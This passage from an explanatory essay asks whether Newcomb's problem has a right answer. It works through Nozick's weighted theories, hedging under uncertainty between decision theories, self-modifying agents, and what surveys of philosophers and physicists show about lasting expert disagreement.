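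- The visible box is empty. Taking it adds nothing, so CDT is indifferent, while one-boxing is $980,000 better under EDT. The rule says to take one box.
- The visible box holds $980,000. Both choices are worth $990,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is $980,000 better under CDT. The rule says to take both.

With the usual $1,000 in the visible box, each choice is better on one sharpening, so the rule permits both. But Bales also describes a stricter principle, which recommends the option with the highest total value across all sharpenings. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing is $799,000 better under EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT, so its total is higher by $798,000. Bales leaves readers to choose between this kind of principle and one that permits either choice. There could therefore be a fact about which choice makes sense even if there is none about which is rational.

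Some of CDT's recommendations seem plainly wrong, which is a problem for this pluralism. Elga's Professor Causey follows CDT when he keeps touching electrical outlets that hurt him. If CDT is one legitimate sharpening of "rational", his behaviour isn't definitely irrational. Adding more sharpenings can't help, because touching the outlet is still permissible on the causal one. To call him definitely irrational, a pluralist would have to replace standard CDT with a revised version, and make a similar change to EDT for Professor Evidentia.

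### Nozick's weights

When Nozick came to give weight to both kinds of reasoning, he valued an act by a weighted sum of its causal and evidential utility, as *Nozick's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, explains. He also wanted to add symbolic utility, the value of what an act expresses or stands for. Without that extra term, the value of an act A is:

weight on CDT × U(A) + weight on EDT × V(A)

U and V are the efficacy value and news value of the act. Suppose the two weights add up to 1, and let w be the weight on EDT, R the predictor's accuracy, L the large prize and s the small one. One-boxing has an advantage of (2R − 1) × L − s under EDT and a disadvantage of s under CDT. The weighted advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

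w × (2R − 1) × L − s

With a 99% accurate predictor and a $1 million prize, someone who gives EDT 10% weight will take one box as long as the visible box holds less than $98,000. At 90% weight, the limit is $882,000.

| Visible box | CDT alone | 10% weight on EDT | 90% weight on EDT | EDT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| $1,000 | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
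| $100,000 | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| $900,000 | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

Nozick's evidence for the weights was that people change their answers in roughly this way. Two-boxers waver when the visible prize is $1, and according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he thought that all but the most stubborn one-boxers would take both boxes if that prize were $900,000. MacAskill and his co-authors also report a study they ran with others, in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT.

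But people could change their answers in this way while following a single theory. When the visible box holds $1, a causal theorist should take only the other box if he thinks there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that his choice determines what is in it. EDT recommends taking both boxes when the visible one holds $900,000, unless the predictor is right more than 95% of the time. Schmidtz and Wright agree with Nozick that nobody should be absolutely confident in one principle, but they attribute much of the doubt to the story's vagueness about what causes what. To test Nozick's explanation, researchers would have to vary the prizes and ask people how accurate they think the predictor is and how much they think their choice affects what is in the box.

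The theory is also less neutral than it seems. In the standard problem with a 99% accurate predictor, it favours one-boxing whenever EDT gets more than about 0.1% of the weight, so two-boxers would have to dismiss evidential reasoning almost completely to keep their answer.

Slate calls Nozick's conclusion "unhelpful", and his formula does give little guidance because it leaves the weights open. Two people with weights of 10% and 90% will disagree when the visible box holds $100,000. If neither person's choice of weights is a mistake, Nozick's theory is a version of the value view. But if one set of weights is correct, there is a single right answer, and the dispute is about what the weights should be.

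### Uncertainty about which theory is true

MacAskill uses almost the same arithmetic but treats the weights as credences, so a weight of 10% on EDT means you think EDT has a 10% chance of being the correct theory. In Nozick's proposal, the weights measure how much force each kind of reasoning has. A person could be certain that Nozick was right and still give each theory a weight of one half.

MacAskill and his co-authors show what is at stake using a version of the problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The visible box holds one dose and the opaque box may hold ten. For $5, you can read a book from the year 10,000 that contains the correct decision theory, with arguments that will convince everyone. Both CDT and EDT imply that buying the book wastes money, because each recommends acting on its own answer at once. Yet refusing to spend $5 seems reckless when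 lives depend on the choice.

Suppose you are 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one extra life. Weighting by your credences gives 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 in favour of one box and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in favour of both, so without the book you should just barely take both. The book has a 10% chance of changing your answer, and the change would be worth 8.8 lives, so reading it is worth 0.88 lives on average.

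The calculation assumes that the book could exist. On Nozick's view, the book could at best tell you the correct weights, and on Bales's it would explain that the question has no definite answer. *Realism and Rationality* points out that a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain about facts that he thinks don't exist, although he might feel torn in a similar way. Willingness to buy the book is therefore no evidence that there is a right answer, because buying it would make sense for anyone who thought there might be one.

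*The Evidentialist's Wager* goes on to argue that altruists should usually follow EDT even if they are much more confident in CDT. The universe is probably very large and contains many people who resemble you and face similar choices. If you take one box, that is evidence that they will too, and that they will find the ten doses. This raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because your choice has no effect on theirs. For example, if 12 people including you were sure to choose alike, and you cared about all the patients equally, a 1% credence in EDT would be enough:

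- In favour of one box: 0.01 × 12 × 8.8 = 1.056 lives
- In favour of both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives

The same reasoning applies to someone who is uncertain between CDT and FDT. The argument works only if value under one theory can be compared with value under the other, and if there are many similar people whose choices are correlated with yours. It also assumes that people should hedge between theories instead of following the true one. Even if all of this is right, the argument gives a reason to act a certain way but doesn't make EDT any more likely to be true.

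### A right answer without a single formula

In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) thinks there is a fact about which options are rational in each decision, despite the repeated failure of decision theories, and that two-boxing is required in Newcomb's problem. He suggests that the mistake is to look for one formula that covers every case, because different decisions call for different formulas, depending on which of them can guide the person choosing.

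His argument uses a game with a white box and a black box, one of which holds $100. You point to a box and get what is in it, plus $5 if you point with your right hand. A predictor that wants to frustrate you has put the $100 in the box it expected you not to choose. Because it scanned only half of your brain, it is right 90% of the time about people who point with their right hand and 50% of the time about people who use their left. Pointing with the right hand therefore earns $15 on average, and pointing with the left earns $50. But whichever box holds the $100, you would get $5 more by pointing to the same box with your right hand instead of your left.

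Spencer thinks it is rational to use the left hand when you may point to either box. But if the rules forbid pointing to the black box, you can only choose which hand to use to point to the white one. This is a Newcomb's problem, so he thinks you must use the right hand. No formula that scores each option separately can give both answers, because removing the black box doesn't change the scores of the two white-box options.

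An evidentialist can answer that the left hand is better in both games, so one formula is enough. Spencer's argument will persuade only people who already think two-boxing is correct, but it lets them accept counterexamples to CDT without accepting that all answers to Newcomb's problem are equally good.

### Whether agents would converge by improving themselves

A more direct argument that decision theory resembles values is based on what would happen if intelligent agents could rewrite their own decision procedures. Agents who disagree about facts should tend to agree as they gather evidence, but nobody expects agents with different goals to end up with the same goals. If agents who start with CDT would improve themselves into a different kind of agent than those who start with EDT, decision theory seems more like a goal than a factual belief.

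Suppose a selfish agent follows CDT and can rewrite its decision procedure at noon on Monday. Later it will play a game with a copy of itself. Each player either keeps $1 or gives it up so that the other gets $10. If a programmer makes the copy on Tuesday, the rewrite will affect both players. Each will get $10 if the new procedure is to give and $1 if it is to keep, so CDT recommends a procedure of giving.

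If the programmer made the copy on Sunday and sent it too far away for any signal to reach it before the game, the rewrite can't affect what it does. Let p be the probability that the distant copy gives:

- Giving: p × $10
- Keeping: p × $10 + $1

CDT therefore recommends a procedure that keeps the dollar when it plays against this copy. If the two players are 90% likely to choose alike, an agent who starts with EDT values giving the dollar at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and keeping it at 0.1 × $10 + $1 = $2, so EDT recommends a procedure that gives.

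The two agents have the same information and both care only about their own money. After rewriting themselves, they will act alike in some situations but not in others:

| Situation | Agent that started with CDT | Agent that started with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor examines the rewritten agent and then fills the boxes | One box | One box |
| The predictor filled the boxes before the rewrite | Both boxes | One box |
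| The copy comes from the rewritten agent | Gives | Gives |
| The copy left before the rewrite and is out of reach | Keeps | Gives |

Neither agent has a reason, by its own standards, to adopt the other's procedure. More intelligence would help each agent carry out its calculations but would not obviously change the result.

### The realist's answers

The table also shows a good deal of agreement, and a realist can point out that factual beliefs sometimes converge only partly too. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads, and another thinks there is no chance. After ten heads in a row, the first person should be about 91% sure of this. The second will never believe it, however many heads he sees. If the coin does have two heads, he is wrong, and he fails to converge because of his starting belief.

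An agent who starts with CDT might be in the same position. Under its improved procedure, it treats a copy from Sunday differently from a copy from Tuesday, which suggests a bad start. If it had been able to rewrite itself a week earlier, it would have cooperated with both. A realist who rejects CDT can say that the cut-off date is an accident of the agent's history, unrelated to good reasoning. A causal theorist will answer that the date matters because the agent could influence only what came after it.

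The comparison with the coin shows that there can be a right answer even when experts fail to agree on it. It is less useful for establishing that Newcomb's problem has one, because anyone can check the coin by turning it over, whereas the payoffs in Newcomb's problem don't provide a neutral way to check an answer.

Realists can also deny that values and decision theory are separate. People's goals are often vague or in conflict, and they need some standard of good reasoning to turn them into consistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't rank the three options, and might pay for one swap after another until he is back to the option he started with. Under decision theory, he has to change at least one of these preferences, so the theory constrains his values as well as helping him act on them.

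The requirement of coherence is weaker than it looks, as a comment on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* explains. A man buys a sedan for $10,000, pays $5 to swap it for a motorcycle, pays another $5 to swap that for a sports car, and sells the sports car for $9,995. He has lost $15, but he has driven three vehicles, which may be what he wanted. Until we know what he cares about, we can't say that his choices were incoherent. Given Joyce's theorem, the usual coherence requirements also favour neither CDT nor EDT.

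### What nearly everyone accepts

The value view is implausible as an account of decision theory as a whole, because people on both sides accept so much of it:

- An option's value depends on how good its possible outcomes are and how likely they are. CDT and EDT share this framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, though some theorists also give extra weight to risk.
- If one option is better in every state, and choosing it neither affects the state nor gives any evidence about it, it is the right choice.
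- When an act is evidence of a good result only because it would cause that result, as studying is for passing an exam, both kinds of reasoning support the act.
- Before the predictor makes its prediction, it is better to become or build an agent that takes one box.

Experts still disagree about what someone should do when an act is evidence of something it can't affect, and about whether someone should keep following a plan that was good when they made it. Most everyday decisions raise neither question clearly. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich argues that intuitions about familiar decisions therefore can't settle the choice between CDT and EDT.

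## What lasting disagreement can and cannot prove

Decision theorists share much of the same framework but still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years. One could infer that the problem has no right answer. Philosophers have examined this kind of inference most closely in ethics, where some have argued since antiquity that lasting disagreement counts against the existence of moral facts.

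### From disagreement to the absence of a fact

J. L. Mackie, who thought nobody could face Newcomb's problem, also gave the best-known modern argument from moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that he accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

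Someone could argue in the same way about Newcomb's problem. Many specialists learned about it from two-boxers and many LessWrong readers learned about it from one-boxers, which may explain their answers even if there is no fact about which choice is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation of moral codes is just as compatible with moral facts as with their absence, so it shows at most that the variety of codes is no evidence for such facts. There are facts about chemistry even though chemistry students also get their views from their teachers.

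The argument also needs the premise that if there were a fact, competent people in good conditions would come to agree about it. Believers in moral facts usually reply that conditions have not been good, because people argue from self-interest, prejudice or false beliefs about the consequences of an act. These explanations don't work well for Newcomb's problem, because specialists agree about what is in the boxes and how it got there, and none of them stands to win the million. Parfit gave a more promising explanation of moral disagreement, which is that people had worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. Newcomb's problem has been in print for 57 years, which is also short by the standards of philosophy.

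Another reply is that some questions in a field have no definite answer even though others do, and Bales thinks Newcomb's problem is one that has none. Against the corresponding view in ethics, the encyclopedia reports the objection that competent people would probably notice that a question was indefinite and stop holding firm opinions on it. In 2020 only 3 of the 48 specialists declined to take a side. If the question has no definite answer, nearly all of them have missed this, so a pluralist also has to explain a widespread mistake.

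Critics also object that the argument from disagreement proves too much. *Moral Disagreement, Anti-Realism, and the Worry about Overgeneralization* considers two versions of this objection rather weak. One is that the argument would also rule out facts about disputed matters in physics and history. The other is that the argument refutes itself, because philosophers disagree about its conclusion. The philosopher Prabhpal Singh defends the second version for disagreement among experts. He argues that if their disagreement about ethics showed that there were no moral facts, a parallel argument from their disagreement about the nature of ethics would show that this conclusion was false. The same objection applies to Newcomb's problem, since philosophers also disagree about whether it has a right answer.

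Supporters of the argument can avoid these objections by claiming that only certain kinds of disagreement are evidence against there being a fact of the matter. They then have to show that the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is one of those kinds. One way to check is to compare it with other disputes.

### Other questions that divide philosophers

The 2020 PhilPapers survey had 23 main questions with exactly two answers. In the published results, Newcomb's problem was the sixth most evenly divided of these. The results leave out people who endorsed both answers or neither.

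| Question | More popular answer | Share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Do moral judgements motivate by their nature? | Yes (internalism) | 51% |
| Is a name's meaning just the thing it names? | Yes (Millian view) | 52% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes | 52% |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No (nominalism) | 52% |
| Would you survive teleportation that rebuilt you from new matter? | No | 53% |
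| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | 56% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 62% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes | 70% |
| Does God exist? | No | 78% |

How evenly a question divides philosophers seems to be a poor guide to whether it has an answer. Many people who doubt that beauty is objective would still say that numbers either exist or don't, yet the two questions divide philosophers to the same degree. Whether God exists is about as clear a factual question as philosophy has, yet only 78% of philosophers who take a side on it agree with the majority. Two-boxing has the same 78% share among specialists who took a side, which would therefore not be unusual for a question of fact.

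In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

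Chalmers's first explanation is that philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject with little loss. Two-boxers, for example, argue that if you would take both boxes whatever you learned about their contents, you should take both without looking. Ahmed rejects this step without giving up anything he cares about. Chalmers thinks such arguments tend to produce more sophisticated versions of each position instead of agreement, and that philosophers agree more easily on what is false than on what is true. Recent decision theory fits this pattern. Cases like Frustrating Boxes count against standard CDT, but its supporters can revise the theory and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

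He also considers the possibility that there are no objective truths for philosophers to converge on. He has some sympathy for this view about ethics, but it is only one of seven explanations that he thinks may be partly right. Others are that people use the same words differently, that philosophical claims are far from any clear data, and that human minds are poorly suited to these questions. Every explanation except the lack of objective truths would leave room for a right answer to Newcomb's problem.

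Philosophers' working habits may also help prolong the disagreement. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers are highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted, and that some even consider doing so anti-philosophical. When philosophers keep reopening questions, a dispute can continue long after one side has found the better argument.

Chalmers also mentions that disagreement is part of what makes a question important to a field, which limits what Newcomb's problem can show about decision theory as a whole. Nobody has written a book of essays on whether the student should study for his exam, because nobody defends the student. Philosophers kept working on Newcomb's problem because they disagreed about it, so it is no more typical of decisions in general than supreme court cases are of legal disputes.

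### Physicists and quantum mechanics

The natural sciences also have a lasting dispute. Quantum mechanics predicts experimental results very accurately, but physicists disagree about what its mathematics implies about reality. In July 2025 *Nature* published a survey of more than 1,100 researchers, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

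The most popular view, with 36%, was the Copenhagen interpretation, which treats a particle's properties as unsettled until someone measures them. Another 17% favoured views that take the theory to describe only what we know, and 15% favoured many worlds, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. Another 7% thought particles follow definite paths guided by waves.

The dispute behind these percentages doesn't seem close to ending. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a variety of views across all generations of physicists. In a 2011 conference poll described in MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013), 42% chose Copenhagen and 18% many worlds, but the poll had only 33 participants, so a comparison with it could easily miss a large change since then.

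The dispute over interpreting quantum mechanics resembles the one over Newcomb's problem. All the physicists do the same calculations, and the interpretations broadly predict the same results, just as one-boxers and two-boxers agree about who will end up with how much. In both disputes, specialists also differ from the wider field. Only 20% of those who had worked on the philosophy or foundations of quantum mechanics chose Copenhagen, compared with almost half of the experimental physicists. That could be because specialists have learned what is wrong with it, or because physicists who were already dissatisfied with it went into foundations.

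Even the way researchers describe their choice sounds like the value view. Those who work on foundations say you have to decide which sacrifice you can live with, such as accepting countless universes that nobody can visit. The physicist Renato Renner calls the decision "a very deeply emotional thing". But whether those universes exist doesn't depend on what anyone can live with, so people's values can decide which answer they accept even when the question has a right answer.

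However, the dispute over quantum mechanics is not clearly about facts. When *Nature* asked whether an unobserved electron in the double-slit experiment passes through both slits, 48% of respondents called the question meaningless. Someone who thinks Newcomb's problem has no answer can say that parts of the quantum dispute have none either. Physicists also have more hope of new evidence than decision theorists do, since 58% expect experiments to help decide between the interpretations.

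Astronomy provides a clearer case. The blog post *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics* notes that only a handful of astronomers accepted Copernicus's view that the Earth orbits the Sun before Galileo's telescope observations in 1609. Most experts were wrong until they had a better instrument.

### What the split is worth as evidence

A calculation can show how much lasting disagreement should change someone's mind. Suppose you start out thinking three possibilities are equally likely: Newcomb's problem has a right answer that is easy to find, it has one that is hard to find, or it has none. Suppose also that the probability of experts still being divided after fifty years is 0.1 if the answer is easy to find, and 0.8 in the other two cases. These numbers are invented, and only their rough sizes matter.

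To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of what we observed if that hypothesis is true, then divide each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

| | Starting probability | Chance of a fifty-year split | Product | Probability after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily found answer | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 6% |
| Hard answer | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 47% |
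| No answer | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 47% |

The lasting split among experts is strong evidence against an easily found answer. It does not help show whether the answer is hard to find or does not exist, because a split is equally likely in either case. Even if a split were certain when there is no answer, the probability of no answer would rise only to 53%. To raise it to 90%, you would have to think that experts had only about a 1% chance of still being divided over a hard question, which would make hard questions less likely to divide experts than easy ones.

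To tell whether Newcomb's problem has an answer that is hard to find or no answer at all, you need evidence that is more likely in one case than in the other. The size of the majority among specialists might seem to be such evidence.

### Adding the specialists' majority

Of the 45 specialists who took a side in 2020, 35 chose two boxes. Suppose this split has already persuaded you to disregard the possibility that the right answer is easy to find. You think there is a 50% chance that there is no right answer, a 25% chance that two-boxing is right but hard to establish, and a 25% chance that one-boxing is right but hard to establish. Each specialist has a 60% chance of finding the right answer if there is one, and is equally likely to choose either option if there is none. These probabilities are also invented.

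If the specialists judge independently, a 35 to 10 majority for two-boxing is about 63 times (1.2³⁵ × 0.8¹⁰) as likely if two-boxing is right as it is if there is no right answer. That majority would raise the probability that two-boxing is right from 25% to 97%.

But if shared reading and teachers mean that the 45 judgements count as only about 8 independent ones, split roughly 6 to 2, the probability that two-boxing is right rises only to 45%.

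The way specialists are selected and taught might also favour two-boxing whether or not it is correct. Suppose a specialist has an 80% chance of choosing two boxes if two-boxing is right, 75% if there is no right answer and 70% if one-boxing is right. A majority of 6 to 2 is then almost equally likely in all three cases, so it should barely change how likely you think each case is.

| How you treat the majority | Two-boxing is right | One-boxing is right | No right answer |
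|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 45 independent judgements | 97% | Under 0.01% | 3% |
| Worth 8 independent judgements | 45% | 9% | 47% |
| Worth 8, with a general pull towards two boxes | 24% | 24% | 51% |

The same 45 answers can therefore be almost conclusive evidence or almost none, depending on how the specialists reached them. The surveys don't show which of these assumptions is closest to the truth. Some of the strength of the evidence in the second row also comes from assuming that specialists would divide evenly if there were no right answer, which the value view doesn't imply.

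### What one person should do about the split

A two-boxer who learns that many thoughtful people take one box has to decide whether to become less confident. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone whose evidence and reasoning skill are about as good as yours for answering the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study of peer disagreement a "mere infant" compared with most of the encyclopedia's topics.

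Elga and the philosopher David Christensen have defended conciliatory views, on which you should move towards your peer's opinion. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should stay confident, because they are equally likely to have made the mistake. If the same holds for Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer and a one-boxer who are each 90% sure of their own answer should both end up near 50%.

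Steadfast views allow at least some people to keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that splitting the difference treats someone who has evaluated the evidence correctly just like someone who has not. It would also mean that two people with badly supported opinions could make a compromise between them reasonable just by meeting. Kelly thinks you should consider all your evidence, including both the original arguments and the fact that a peer disagrees. If the case for two-boxing is better, a person who has understood it may stay more confident than her opponent should. But Neal and Ahmed could each claim to be the one who has understood the better case.

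Able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so people who hold it seemingly should become less confident in it. The view also assumes that one of the two people who disagree is mistaken. If the choice between CDT and EDT rests on basic commitments, learning that someone disagrees is more like learning that she prefers a different kind of music. A person who is unsure whether there is a right answer should therefore respond to the disagreement partly by taking the value view more seriously, as well as by moving towards the other side.

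Losing confidence would affect two-boxers' choices more than one-boxers'. Suppose people should hedge between theories, as MacAskill and his co-authors argue, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. With the usual prizes, someone who is 99.99% sure of CDT and gives EDT the remaining 0.01% should still take both boxes. If disagreement with a peer lowers her confidence in CDT to 99%, she should take only one. A one-boxer whose confidence falls by the same amount has no reason to change her choice. Two-boxers can avoid this result by rejecting hedging, but high confidence in CDT isn't enough unless it is close to certainty.

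How much specialists and AI-safety researchers should influence each other depends on whether they are peers. The post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* also favours one-boxing, but treats the experts' majority as a reason to re-examine that view. Christensen's position favours the second reaction, because he holds that you must judge the other person's reliability independently of the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any opponent just for disagreeing.

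There are independent reasons to be cautious about both groups. Most LessWrong readers have much less training in decision theory than specialists do, but that training could itself mislead people. Elga's Professor Causey, an expert in avoiding shocks who keeps getting them, caricatures this possibility.

Whether you count the LessWrong readers makes a large difference to the invented calculation. Suppose their answers are worth about 10 independent judgements, 9 of them for one-boxing. If you treat the readers as equally reliable, the combined total is 11 to 7 for one-boxing, which gives a 40% probability that one-boxing is right, 8% that two-boxing is right and 52% that there is no right answer. If you leave the readers out, two-boxing stays ahead of one-boxing.

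It would be a mistake to accept or reject the whole AI-safety community as specialists' peers. Researchers such as Levinstein and Soares, who have published on the subject in a leading philosophy journal, have a good claim to be peers, but several hundred survey respondents do not. Both groups could take the capability questions written for language models, which would compare their understanding of the theories without assuming that either answer is right. But even if a two-boxing specialist decides that AI-safety researchers are not her peers, she still disagrees with some fellow specialists who take one box and know the same literature.
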